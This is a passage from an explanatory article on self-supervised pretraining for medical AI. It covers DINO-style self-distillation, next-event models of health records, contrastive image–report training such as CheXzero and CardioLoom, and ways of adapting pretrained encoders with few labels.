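DINO guards against the first outcome by centring, which means keeping a running average of each of the teacher's scores and subtracting that average. If one output scores highly for every image, its average is also high, so the subtraction offsets its high score. On its own, centring would push the teacher towards an even spread, so DINO also sharpens the teacher's output by dividing the scores by a small number before converting them to probabilities. Without this division, scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 37%, 33% and 30%. Dividing them by 0.04, DINO's initial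 setting, gives roughly 92%, 7.5% and 0.6%.

The evidence that this balance works is experimental. When Caron and colleagues removed either centring or sharpening, the networks collapsed. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) confirmed the result for centring. Updating the teacher slowly also matters. When Caron's team copied the student into the teacher at every step, a classifier that compared embeddings was right 0.1% of the time on 1,000 categories, which is no better than chance. With the slow update, it was right 72.8% of the time.

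*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds a form of masking. It hides some image patches from the student but not from the teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output for those patches. The student therefore learns to predict a description of each hidden patch rather than its pixels. The method also penalises embeddings that lie close together. For each image in a batch, the penalty includes −log d, where d is the distance from the image's embedding to the nearest other embedding, so the penalty grows without limit as d approaches zero. Oquab and colleagues trained their model on 142 million images, selected from 1.2 billion on the web for their resemblance to images in curated collections.

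### Virchow

In *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2 to train Virchow, a tissue-slide encoder with 632 million weights. They trained it on 1,488,550 slides from 119,629 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. All the slides had the same routine stain, which colours cell nuclei blue and their surroundings pink, and all the scanners were made by Leica.

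A digital slide can be more than 100,000 pixels wide, far too large to feed into the network whole. The Virchow team cut the slides into tiles of about 224 by 224 pixels and kept those with at least 25% tissue. This left about 13 billion tiles, and they drew 2 billion of those for training. The model turns each tile into an embedding of 2,560 numbers. Half of them describe the tile as a whole, and the rest are an average over its patches.

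The team then trained a second network to combine all the tile embeddings from a specimen into one estimate of whether it contained cancer. This step did use labels, which a program extracted from pathology reports, with about 40,000 specimens for training and validation. The resulting detector had an AUC of 0.950 across 16 types of cancer, compared with 0.907 to 0.940 for the same procedure with three earlier encoders. Those encoders differed from Virchow in size and training data, and some in method, so the comparison doesn't show how much self-distillation contributed.

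Choosing training data is harder in pathology than on the web. Oquab's team grouped similar web images so that common subjects wouldn't dominate. Vorontsov and colleagues questioned whether such clustering suits pathology, where a later task may depend on a rare pattern. They left open how to remove repetitive tiles without losing rare ones.

### Predicting the next event in a health record

A health record lists events in order, so a model can be trained to predict what happened next. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a model that Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, built this way with Microsoft and Yale. The largest version has a billion weights, and the training data contained 115 billion events from 118 million patients.

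The program first translates each record into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 7,105. A history begins with tokens for sex, race and age, and the events follow in order. The table shows how part of an imaginary patient's record might look.

| Event | Tokens |
|---|---|
| A clinic visit begins | type of visit; department |
| Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (code E11.65) | E11; 65 |
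| Blood sugar test (HbA1c) in the highest tenth of results | HbA1c; tenth 10 |
| Order for metformin, a diabetes drug (code A10BA02) | A10; BA; 02 |
| The visit ends | end of visit |
| Four months pass | 3–6 months |

Splitting the codes lets related events share tokens. Every form of type 2 diabetes begins with E11, so the model can apply what it learns about a common form to a rare one. The network reads the sequence from the start and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is

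error = −Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

The actual next token adds 0.22 to the error if the model gave it a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if the model gave it 20%.

These choices limit what the model can learn. Because Comet records only which tenth a test result falls into, a slightly high potassium level and a life-threatening one can become the same token. *Representation Before Training* (2026) points out that later stages cannot recover detail lost in this conversion. Comet also leaves out doctors' notes, images and vital signs.

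Developers also choose how often each patient appears in training. They often join all the records into one long stream and sample windows from it, which gives patients with long records more influence. In MIMIC-IV, a public collection from a Boston hospital, the median record has 338 tokens, so one patient with 10,000 tokens counts as much as about 30 typical patients. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) changed the sampling to give shorter records more weight and stopped the model from using one patient's events to predict another's. The average F1 score over four prediction tasks rose by 9.3% in relative terms, with no change to the model or the data.

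A next-event model can estimate risks without further training. Given a patient's history, it picks the next token at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, producing one possible future. The estimated risk is the share of simulated futures in which the event occurs before a set deadline. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) defines this quantity formally. If 3 of 60 futures contain a stroke, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. With 60 futures, the lowest possible estimate above zero is 1.7%, which is too coarse for rare diseases. Running more simulations reduces both problems but takes more computing.

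Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models trained separately for each of 78 tasks. The largest version of Comet matched or beat them on most tasks. It predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days with an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best task-specific model. But for patients treated for high cholesterol, it did worse on every diagnosis tested, and the team could not explain why. The test patients came from the same pool of health systems as the training patients, so this was an internal validation.

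### Why useful features might emerge, and why they might not

A model can predict hidden patches and future events only to the extent that they share information with the data the model is given. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) says that masked training requires the encoder to extract the information that patches have in common. Disease often produces such shared information. Failing kidneys, for example, affect many blood tests and prescriptions at once, so a model that represents the condition can predict all of them better than one that treats each separately.

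There is some direct evidence that models can learn useful structure without labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes a test that used a network's attention, the weight it gives to each image patch, to outline objects in photographs. On a measure of overlap with the true outlines, a DINO network, trained without labels, scored 45.9, while a network trained with labels on the same images scored 27.3. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on 800,035 unlabelled electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its AUC for detecting a severely weakened heart was 0.949 on outside data, compared with 0.894 for a model trained from scratch, and pretraining helped in 11 of 12 tasks.

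But nothing in these training targets refers to disease. A network can reduce its error by learning anything that helps it predict the hidden pixels, including which scanner produced the image. Suppose half of a collection's images come from a scanner with an average brightness of 100 and half from one with an average of 140. A network that ignores the scanner does best by guessing 120, which adds 20² = 400 to the squared error of every hidden pixel. If a lesion darkens 2% of the pixels by 40, ignoring it adds only 0.02 × 40² = 32 on average. Recognising the scanner therefore reduces the error more than 12 times as much as recognising the lesion, and it is far easier because any visible patch reveals the brightness.

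An encoder can represent both kinds of information, so it won't necessarily lose the lesion. Developers can also weaken the incentive by rescaling each target patch by its own average and spread, which would remove the difference in brightness in this example but not differences in sharpness or noise. Kaiming He and colleagues got better features this way.

Tissue slides pose the same problem for self-distillation. Their colour varies with the staining protocol, the dye batch and the scanning conditions (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*). Two crops of one tile share all of these, so a student can match the teacher partly by the shade of pink. DINO's random colour changes make this cue less reliable, but they can't reproduce every difference between laboratories, and colour sometimes carries diagnostic information.

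Just as an imaging model can learn features of the scanner, a model trained to predict the next event in a health record learns how the hospital works, including which tests doctors order and which codes they enter, as well as how diseases develop. Comet often flagged patients as at risk weeks before their diagnosis, but Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't tell whether the model detected the disease early or picked up signs that doctors were already investigating it. Epic's sepsis model raised the same doubt because it used antibiotic orders as an input.

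Researchers have found a good deal of information about the hospital in embeddings, but its presence alone does no harm. Pretraining without labels cannot teach a model that one hospital has more pneumonia than another, because the data contain no pneumonia labels. Health records are an exception, since diagnoses are among the tokens. The model can learn the association later, when developers fine-tune it on labelled images. If the encoder already separates the hospitals, the model can easily learn to use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Developers who fine-tune on pooled data therefore need to match disease rates across hospitals.

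## What does contrastive learning add?

Contrastive learning adds comparison with other items, whereas a network that fills in hidden patches or matches two crops of an image learns mainly from one image at a time. The model learns to pick the one candidate in a set that belongs with a given image. That candidate can be an altered copy of the same scan or the radiologist's report on it. Reports matter more to the argument for replacing task-specific models because they bring medical language into pretraining without extra labelling, and a model that can match X-rays to sentences can score an X-ray for a disease it was given no labels for.

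### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains on batches of B X-rays and their B reports. One encoder turns each X-ray into an embedding, and another turns each report into an embedding with the same number of dimensions. The program rescales every embedding to length 1, then measures the similarity of an X-ray and a report by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding the products. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

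An X-ray and its own report form the positive pair, and the other B − 1 reports are the negatives. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between X-ray i and report j, the loss for X-ray i is

lossᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)]

where j runs over all B reports, including the right one. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the correct match. CheXNet's error used the same −log p, but here the model chooses among reports instead of between pneumonia and no pneumonia. The usual name for this loss is InfoNCE, which *Foundation Models for ECG* (2024) gives as the typical example of a contrastive loss. Programs normally compute it in the other direction too, with each report choosing among the X-rays, and combine the two.

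The temperature τ controls how much a difference in similarity counts. Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 to its own report, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two others.

| Report | Similarity | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.8 | 99.2% | 62% |
| Another patient's | 0.3 | 0.7% | 23% |
| A third patient's | 0.1 | 0.1% | 15% |

The loss is 0.008 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.48 at 0.5. At 0.1 the model has almost nothing left to learn from these three reports, while at 0.5 training would continue to raise the similarity of the correct pair and lower that of the others.

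Training lowers each wrong report's similarity in proportion to the probability the model gave it, so the temperature also affects which reports are pushed down most. At a temperature of 0.1, the report with similarity 0.3 is pushed down about seven times as hard as the report with similarity 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, it is pushed down only one and a half times as hard. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the wrong reports with the highest similarity. This helps if such a report differs in a clinically important detail, but does harm if it describes another patient with the same disease.

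The negatives also prevent collapse, the failure that DINO avoids by centring and sharpening. A model that gave every input the same embedding would assign each of the B reports in a batch a probability of 1/B. Its loss would be log B, or 4.16 in a batch of 64, which training could easily reduce. But the method needs plenty of negatives. In a batch of three, an X-ray showing a pacemaker is easy to match if neither of the other reports mentions one. In a batch of several hundred, a few reports will probably mention pacemakers, and the model has to use finer details to tell them apart.

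### Two altered copies of one scan

SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, learns from images without reports. It makes two randomly altered copies of every image and treats them as a positive pair. A batch of 256 images gives 512 copies, so each copy has one match and 510 negatives. MoCo, from Kaiming He and others at Facebook, gets many negatives without large batches by keeping embeddings from earlier batches in a queue. The encoder that produces these embeddings changes slowly, like DINO's teacher, so that old and new embeddings stay comparable. Medical teams have adopted both methods, and REMEDIS, Google's system for medical images, builds on SimCLR.

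de Almeida and colleagues list rotation, added noise and partial masking as typical alterations. The choice matters a great deal, because the encoder learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. If half of the copies are mirror images, the easiest way to give both copies similar embeddings is to stop representing left and right. This does no harm with photographs of dogs. In a chest X-ray, however, a heart on the right-hand side is a rare abnormality called dextrocardia, and a mirrored normal X-ray looks much the same. Random cropping carries a similar risk. If a small tumour appears in one crop and not in the other, training rewards the encoder for leaving it out.

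The problem arises with electrocardiograms (ECGs), where doctors suspect a thickened heart muscle if the voltages are high. One common rule adds the heights of two particular waves and treats a total above 3.5 millivolts as high. Suppose a patient's total is 4.0 millivolts and the program shrinks one copy of the recording by 30%, which is harmless for most kinds of signal. The copy's total falls to 2.8, which is normal, but training still pushes the encoder to give both recordings the same embedding.

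Timing matters just as much. *ACL-ECG* notes that a missing P wave, the small bump before each heartbeat, can mean that the heart's natural pacemaker has paused, and that a widened QRS complex, the main spike, can indicate a conduction block. Masking a fraction of a second can remove a P wave. Stretching a recording by 30% widens a normal QRS complex from 100 milliseconds to 130, above the usual limit of 120.

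Developers cannot detect this problem from the loss, because the loss falls as the encoder learns to ignore the sign. They therefore need clinical knowledge to choose alterations, even though they need no labels. The encoder may still keep some of the information that the loss discourages, because developers usually place a small extra network between the encoder and the loss and discard it after training.

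Pairing real recordings from the same patient avoids the need to alter recordings artificially. *Patient Contrastive Learning* (2021) used this approach with ECGs. Sun, Yang and Dong (2025) justify it in *Enhancing Contrastive Learning-based Electrocardiogram Pretrained Model with Patient Memory Queue* on the grounds that a patient's recordings share features that distinguish them from other people's. Because a batch may contain too few such pairs, they store many patients' embeddings in a queue, much as MoCo does.

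In *PACE-ECG* (2026), a model trained this way predicted heart failure and death after a heart attack better than an ECG foundation model 41 times its size, on both internal and external data. For these outcomes, at least, a good choice of pairs made up for the smaller network. An obvious weakness of the method is that if one recording in a pair comes from before a heart attack and the other from after it, training pushes the encoder to ignore the heart attack.

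Learning by contrasting images can improve a model's performance when few labels are available. According to *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a contrastive chest X-ray model called CheSS raised the mean AUC on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, by 11.4% over training from scratch when developers used only 1% of the labels. But an encoder trained on images alone doesn't link image features to words, so developers still need labelled examples of a disease to get a diagnosis from it.

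### From ConVIRT to CheXzero

Radiologists already write a report describing nearly every scan they read. ConVIRT, a Stanford method from 2020, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on X-rays and these reports. OpenAI's CLIP simplified the method a year later and applied it to 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP became famous for recognising objects without labelled examples. A user wrote a sentence for each possible category, and the model picked the sentence most similar to the image.

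Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) brought this procedure back to medicine with CheXzero, described in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. They started from CLIP's weights and continued training on 377,110 X-rays and their reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. For the main model, they used only each report's "impression", the short summary at the end.

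To test for pneumonia, the program computes the embeddings of the X-ray and of two short texts, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". If the similarities are s₊ and s₋, the contrastive formula with two candidates gives

probability of pneumonia = exp(s₊ / τ) / [exp(s₊ / τ) + exp(s₋ / τ)]

With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 62%. Only the difference between the two similarities matters. Changing the temperature would change the probability but not the AUC. The probability needs to be checked against real cases before anyone relies on it, because training does not tie it to how common pneumonia is.

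This is a zero-shot diagnosis, made without any labelled example of the task. To add another disease, a user writes another pair of texts instead of collecting labels and retraining. This gives CheXzero a limited form of the flexibility that Moor and colleagues wanted from generalist medical AI. But it can only compare an image with sentences, so it can't measure a gallbladder wall or write a report. It has also learned little about findings that its training reports seldom mention.

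### How accurate was CheXzero?

The team tested CheXzero on five findings in CheXpert, whose X-rays come from a different hospital than the training data. Its mean F1 score was 0.606, compared with 0.619 for three radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did significantly better than the radiologists on enlarged hearts and significantly worse on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Its mean AUC was 0.889, while the best model trained with labels had 0.931.

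Results were more uneven on the physician-annotated part of PadChest, the Spanish collection. CheXzero reached an AUC of at least 0.9 on only 6 of 57 findings and at least 0.7 on 38. Tiu and colleagues compared it with a CheXNet model that had the advantage of being trained on PadChest's own labels. CheXzero scored higher on three of eight categories, including fluid in the lung tissue (0.961 against 0.939). It was slightly worse on pneumonia (0.789 against 0.806) and much worse on pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung (0.766 against 0.873). The pneumothorax result would be hard for a hospital to accept because the condition can be an emergency.

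CheXzero used labelled cases to select among versions of the model, so the claim that it used no labels needs some qualification. Its score comes from averaging the ten versions that did best on a labelled validation set. The best single version scored 0.878.

Moor and colleagues describe contrastive learning as one of the techniques that "dispense with explicit labels", but CheXzero still learned from expert judgment, because every report it trained on was an expert's written opinion of the image. CheXNet's labels came from such reports too. CheXzero's advantage is that nobody had to decide in advance which findings to extract, or build a program to extract them.

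The same tests allow a rough comparison between learning from reports and learning from images alone. The table gives the mean AUC across CheXpert's five findings for each share of labels used after pretraining. MoCo-CXR is a version of MoCo for chest X-rays.

| Model | Pairs used in pretraining | No labels | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXzero | X-ray and report | 0.889 | – | – | – |
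| ConVIRT | X-ray and report | – | 0.870 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| MoCo-CXR | Two copies of an X-ray | – | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.884 |

ConVIRT had a clear lead over MoCo-CXR with few labels and none with all of them. One would expect this if reports help the encoder learn diagnostic distinctions that it could otherwise learn from labels. But the models also differed in other ways. When Tiu and colleagues replaced ConVIRT's image network with a vision transformer, its AUC with 1% of the labels fell from 0.870 to 0.725. That drop is larger than the gap between ConVIRT and MoCo-CXR, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of the reports.

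In the four years since CheXzero, other models have extended its method. MaCo, a chest X-ray model that *MultiCaRe-Thorax* describes, combines contrastive learning with masking and can outline and locate findings without labelled examples, as well as classify images. CMR-CLIP, which Cleveland Clinic (2026) developed with Carnegie Mellon University, matches moving magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the heart with the impressions in their reports. Expert labels are especially scarce for these scans. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI system to interpret cardiac MRI scans with enhanced accuracy*, the team trained it on more than 13,000 patient studies, and it outperformed existing models by up to 35%. Those models included general-purpose systems not specialised for heart scans.

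### ECGs and cardiologists' reports

The largest recent test of report-based training is *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which trained an encoder on 2,781,289 ECGs from 1,298,359 patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, with each ECG paired with a cardiologist's diagnostic report. In addition to the loss that used the reports, a second loss compared two slightly perturbed embeddings of the same ECG. After training, the team kept only the ECG encoder and adapted it to each task with labelled examples, so the results are not zero-shot.

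The tasks covered 45 diagnoses that cardiologists make from an ECG, 39 findings that normally require an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and 5 rare heart diseases. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. Random guessing scores about the same as the disease's prevalence, so 0.6 can be a strong result for a rare condition.

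Yu and colleagues compared CardioLoom with both the same network trained from scratch and DeepECG-SSL, a model pretrained on ECGs without reports. The table shows the mean AUPRC for the ECG diagnoses. The external columns show averages over 203 tests on seven other collections, one of them from a hospital affiliated with Zhongshan.

| Labelled patients | From scratch, internal | DeepECG-SSL, internal | CardioLoom, internal | DeepECG-SSL, external | CardioLoom, external |
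|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,637 | 0.206 | 0.374 | 0.420 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| 16,370 | 0.366 | 0.527 | 0.559 | 0.394 | 0.401 |
| 163,700 | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.424 | 0.425 |

With labels from 16,370 patients, CardioLoom slightly outperformed the network trained from scratch on all 163,700, so it needed about 90% fewer labeled patients. It also did better on external data, scoring 0.401 against the network's 0.394.

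Most of that saving came from pretraining on ECGs alone, not from the reports. With 16,370 labelled patients, ECG-only pretraining raised the score from 0.366 to 0.527, and CardioLoom added another 0.032. The comparison is fairly direct because CardioLoom started from DeepECG-SSL's weights. Even the 0.032 may overstate the reports' contribution, since CardioLoom was also trained on almost 2.8 million more ECGs from the hospital that supplied the internal test patients, and its lead on external data was only 0.007.

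Results beyond routine diagnoses were mixed. For heart failure with weak pumping, which doctors confirm by echocardiogram, CardioLoom scored 0.690 at Zhongshan, compared with 0.676 for DeepECG-SSL and 0.563 for a model trained from scratch. But when Yu's team kept the same alert threshold, CardioLoom's sensitivity dropped from 68% at Zhongshan to 50% at another Shanghai hospital and 44% in Boston.

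It had no consistent advantage on the five rare diseases. The test set contained 115 ECGs from only 11 patients with cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. CardioLoom flagged 57 of these ECGs but also raised 1,220 false alarms, so fewer than one in twenty of its flags were correct.

A second study from 2026 reports a similar reduction in labelled data. ECG-CLIP, built at Scripps Research, learned from over 1.7 million ECGs and clinicians' notes. Across three heart diseases, it matched the next-best model with about 91% less labelled data on average, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026). It beat ECG models pretrained without notes with as few as 10 positive examples of a disease, but this lead generally disappeared as the number of labels increased. ScienceNews.dk's *AI may reveal hidden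 heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* describes the same pattern in Wearable-Echo-FM, which learned from ECGs paired with echocardiograms. Its advantage over a standard network was large with about 0.5% of the training data but modest with all of it.

Report-based training therefore looks most useful for diseases with few labelled cases. The benefit may be smaller for very rare diseases such as amyloidosis, because they may also be rare in the reports used for pretraining.

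### Patients with the same disease

The contrastive loss treats every other patient's report as a wrong match, which is often false. Suppose 30% of the reports in a hospital's archive say only that the chest is normal. In a batch of 64, a healthy patient's X-ray then has about 19 negatives that describe it correctly. The best a model can do is split its probability equally among the 20 matching reports, for a loss of log 20, or about 3.0. If the wording varies a little, the model can get below that only by linking each X-ray to the wording of its own report, for instance by learning which radiologist's phrases go with which scanner.

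Yu and colleagues address this by counting identical reports as additional matches. Their program strips out punctuation and capital letters, finds the set M(i) of reports in the batch with the same text as the one for ECG i, and adds up their probabilities:

lossᵢ = −log [Σⱼ∈M(i) exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)]

If another patient's report in the earlier example were identical to the correct one, both would have a similarity of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.1, the ordinary loss would be 0.69, and training would push the duplicate away. With the change, the loss would be 0.0005.

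The team also sampled common reports less often. A record whose wording occurs 10,000 times in the archive was one tenth as likely to be selected as a record with unique wording. Together, the two changes raised the mean AUPRC by 0.010 with 1% of the labelled patients and by 0.013 with 10%, compared with ordinary CLIP training on the same data. With all the labels, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The fix also misses reports that describe the same disease in different words.

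Other proposals use degrees of similarity. *CLEF* (2025) weights each negative pair of ECGs by how far the two patients differ on an established clinical risk score, so that ECGs from patients with similar risks aren't pushed as far apart. It needs only routinely collected patient data.

*Contrastive Learning for Multi-Label ECG Classification with Jaccard Score–Based Sigmoid Loss* deals with patients who have several diagnoses. A sigmoid loss scores each pair separately instead of dividing one probability among all the candidates. The Jaccard score is the number of diagnoses that two patients share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A patient with an irregular rhythm and a conduction block scores ½ with a patient who has only the irregular rhythm. The score describes the relation better than "match" or "mismatch", but computing it requires every patient's diagnoses, which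 brings back some of the labelling that contrastive learning was supposed to avoid.

Some negatives are too easy. If a batch contains 32 pairs from each of two hospitals with different scanners and reporting styles, a model that recognises only the hospital can rule out half of the reports. Its loss falls from log 64 (4.16) to log 32 (3.47), although it has learned nothing about disease. Developers can remove the incentive to learn hospital differences by filling each batch from a single hospital. Training on only one hospital's archive also removes it, but that hospital's documentation habits may then influence what the encoder learns, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

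### Negation

Radiology reports are full of negations because radiologists record what they looked for and did not find. The contrastive loss only weakly trains a model to handle them properly. If just one report in a batch mentions a pacemaker, the model can match that report to its image from that word alone and gains nothing from the rest of the text. Reports that describe an effusion (fluid around the lungs) also share most of their vocabulary with reports that rule one out. A text encoder can therefore do fairly well at matching while placing "effusion" and "no effusion" close together, even though zero-shot diagnosis depends on telling them apart.

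CheXzero clearly learned something about negation. If its text encoder had ignored the word "no", the prompts with and without it would have been equally similar to every X-ray, and its AUCs would have been 0.5. Its AUC for effusions was 0.932. Its result for X-rays with no findings was weaker, at 0.755 on PadChest compared with 0.871 for CheXNet. That could reflect trouble representing absence or the difficulty of ruling out every disease at once.

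The incentive becomes much stronger if the batch includes a contradictory copy of each report, with "no effusion" changed to "effusion" or the reverse. If the copy in the earlier example has a similarity of 0.75, close to the true report's 0.8, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 rises from 0.008 to 0.48. Nearly all of the gradient that lowers the similarity of wrong reports then acts on the copy, and the model can reduce its loss only by representing the negation. Writing such copies reliably is difficult because a report may express doubt ("effusion cannot be excluded") or mention the same finding in several places.

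Developers can also avoid the problem by diagnosing without sentences. CardioLoom's team discarded the text encoder and trained a classifier for each task, so the model's predictions never depended on comparing a phrase with its negation. The drawback is that every new disease again needs labelled examples.

### What reports leave out

Training an encoder on reports does little to make it represent anything the reports don't mention. For example, to predict a patient's sex from an X-ray, CheXzero's team trained a separate model on full reports, which often mention sex outside the impressions section. It reached an AUC of 0.936. Using the full report doesn't help with a sign that no radiologist recognises, because the sign appears nowhere in the text. Some of the most interesting uses of AI, such as detecting a weak heart from an ECG, depend on signs that doctors can't normally see.

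CardioLoom's results fit this explanation. Its average score on the 39 echocardiogram findings was 0.318, hardly better than the 0.314 and 0.313 of two models pretrained without reports. It scored 0.180 on narrowing of the mitral valve at the second Shanghai hospital, while ECG-FM, one of those two models, scored 0.275. ECG reports describe electrical activity, and a cardiologist reading only the ECG usually can't tell whether a valve is narrowed.

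One remedy is to use other documents about the same patient. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) found that the type of report used in pretraining affects which tasks an ECG encoder performs well on, and its model learned from several types at once. The model scored higher than other ECG foundation models on nearly all the tests that used fewer than the standard 12 leads.

*EchoBridge* (2026) matches ECGs with the text of echocardiogram reports. Its comparisons suggest that adding text isn't enough on its own to improve performance. An ordinary CLIP model had AUCs of 0.704 and 0.672 for echocardiogram findings at two hospitals, compared with 0.708 and 0.703 for SimCLR, which used no text. CLIP had the higher AUPRC at both hospitals, so the ranking depends on the measure.

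Another remedy is to replace the report with a second measurement, which can contain information that no doctor has written down. CARDIAC-FM, from a team that includes Ting Ye of the University of Washington, matches ECGs with MRI scans of the same hearts to predict heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. But far fewer patients have both tests. The team had 57,609 pairs to train on, while CardioLoom's developers took about 48 times as many from a single hospital's reports.

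## How is a pretrained model adapted, and how many labels does that save?

To adapt a pretrained encoder to a new task, developers can leave it unchanged and use its embeddings, adjust a small part of it, or retrain all of it. The best choice depends largely on how many labelled examples they have.

### From fixed embeddings to full fine-tuning

The simplest method requires no further training. A program computes an embedding for each labelled X-ray and for the new patient's X-ray, then copies the label of the closest match or takes a vote among several close matches. Adding a disease can take as little as one labelled example. But the comparison doesn't give more weight to the numbers in the embedding that matter for the disease, so the closest match to a portable X-ray may be another portable X-ray, even if the patients have different diseases.

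A linear probe learns which numbers matter. For an embedding z, it computes

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

where w contains one weight for each number in the embedding, w · z is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. An embedding of 1,024 numbers therefore needs 1,025 trainable numbers. Because the encoder stays fixed, developers can compute each embedding once and store it, which makes training fast and cheap.

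A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the features already in the embedding, and it works poorly with some encoders. Kaiming He's masked autoencoder, for example, did much better after fine-tuning than with a probe. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) compared eight pretrained ECG models in *Benchmarking ECG FMs* and found that one of the best, ECG-CPC, consistently did poorly with a linear probe. It did much better when a small trainable component weighted the different parts of the recording, with the encoder still fixed.

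Bias-only tuning, low-rank updates and full fine-tuning change the encoder itself. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, W has 1,048,576 weights and b has 1,024 biases. Bias-only tuning trains the biases and a new classifier but keeps W fixed. It can raise or lower each of the layer's outputs, but it can't change how the layer combines its inputs.

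LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, also leaves W alone but adds a trainable correction:

y = Wx + (s / r) · BAx + b

A is a grid with r rows and 1,024 columns, and B is a grid with 1,024 rows and r columns, where r is called the rank. The fixed number s sets the size of the correction. At rank 8, A condenses the 1,024 inputs into 8 numbers, and B expands those 8 into 1,024 corrections. Together, the two grids have 2 × 8 × 1,024 = 16,384 trainable numbers, 1.6% of the 1,048,576 they replace.

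B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. After training, developers can add the correction to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. They can also keep one copy of the encoder and a small file of corrections for each task. But the correction depends on only eight weighted sums of the inputs, so LoRA works best if the new task requires a fairly simple adjustment to what the encoder already does.

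Full fine-tuning trains the whole model, but developers often change the encoder more slowly than the new classifier to preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining. Al-Masud's team split each encoder into two parts and trained them at one hundredth and one tenth of the classifier's learning rate. Some of the models failed to train without this precaution.

| Method | What training changes | Trainable numbers in the example layer |
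|---|---|---|
| Nearest labelled example | Nothing | 0 |
| Linear probe | A new classifier | 0 |
| Bias-only tuning | Biases and a new classifier | 1,024 (0.1%) |
| LoRA at rank 8 | Two small grids and a new classifier | 16,384 (1.6%) |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights and a new classifier | 1,049,600 (100%) |

### When full fine-tuning does harm

With few examples, full fine-tuning can lose much of the benefit of pretraining. A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a few dozen scans. The new classifier also starts with random weights, so the first updates to the encoder are partly arbitrary and can damage useful features. A linear probe can overfit too, since its 1,025 parameters are more than enough to fit 51 examples perfectly, but it leaves the encoder unchanged.

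Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, compared the two approaches on computed tomography (CT) scans. They pretrained an encoder on 11,467 lesions from 2,312 patients, using a modified SimCLR that contrasted pieces of scan containing a lesion with pieces without one. The pretraining used no diagnoses, but it relied on lesion locations that people had already marked.

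Their first task was to identify which of eight body sites a lesion came from. With all the labelled data, full fine-tuning had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the eight sites) of 0.804, compared with 0.779 for a linear probe. *Foundation Models for Quantitative Biomarker Discovery in Cancer Imaging* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports 0.72 for a network trained from scratch. With 20% of the data or less, the fine-tuned model no longer had a significant lead over the competing models, but the linear probe still outperformed all of them with 10% of the data.

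The same thing happened when the team predicted whether lung nodules were malignant. Full fine-tuning on 507 nodules gave an AUC of 0.944, but performance dropped sharply with 101. The probe still performed well with 51. On a harder task, predicting whether lung cancer patients would survive for two years, the team had only 291 patients for training and tuning. For one group of patients from elsewhere, the earlier version reports an AUC of 0.637 for the probe, 0.619 for full fine-tuning and 0.531 for training from scratch. All three results are weak, and training from scratch did little better than guessing.

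A few hundred examples may therefore be too few for full fine-tuning, but the threshold varies with the task, the encoder and how careful the developers are. Pai and colleagues didn't test LoRA or bias-only tuning, so their study can't show whether such a compromise would have done better than either extreme.

### REMEDIS

The best-known evidence on saving labels comes from REMEDIS, a training recipe from Google. Azizi, Culp and colleagues designed it for the common case where a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere and has to label its own images to restore the model's accuracy (*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, 2022).

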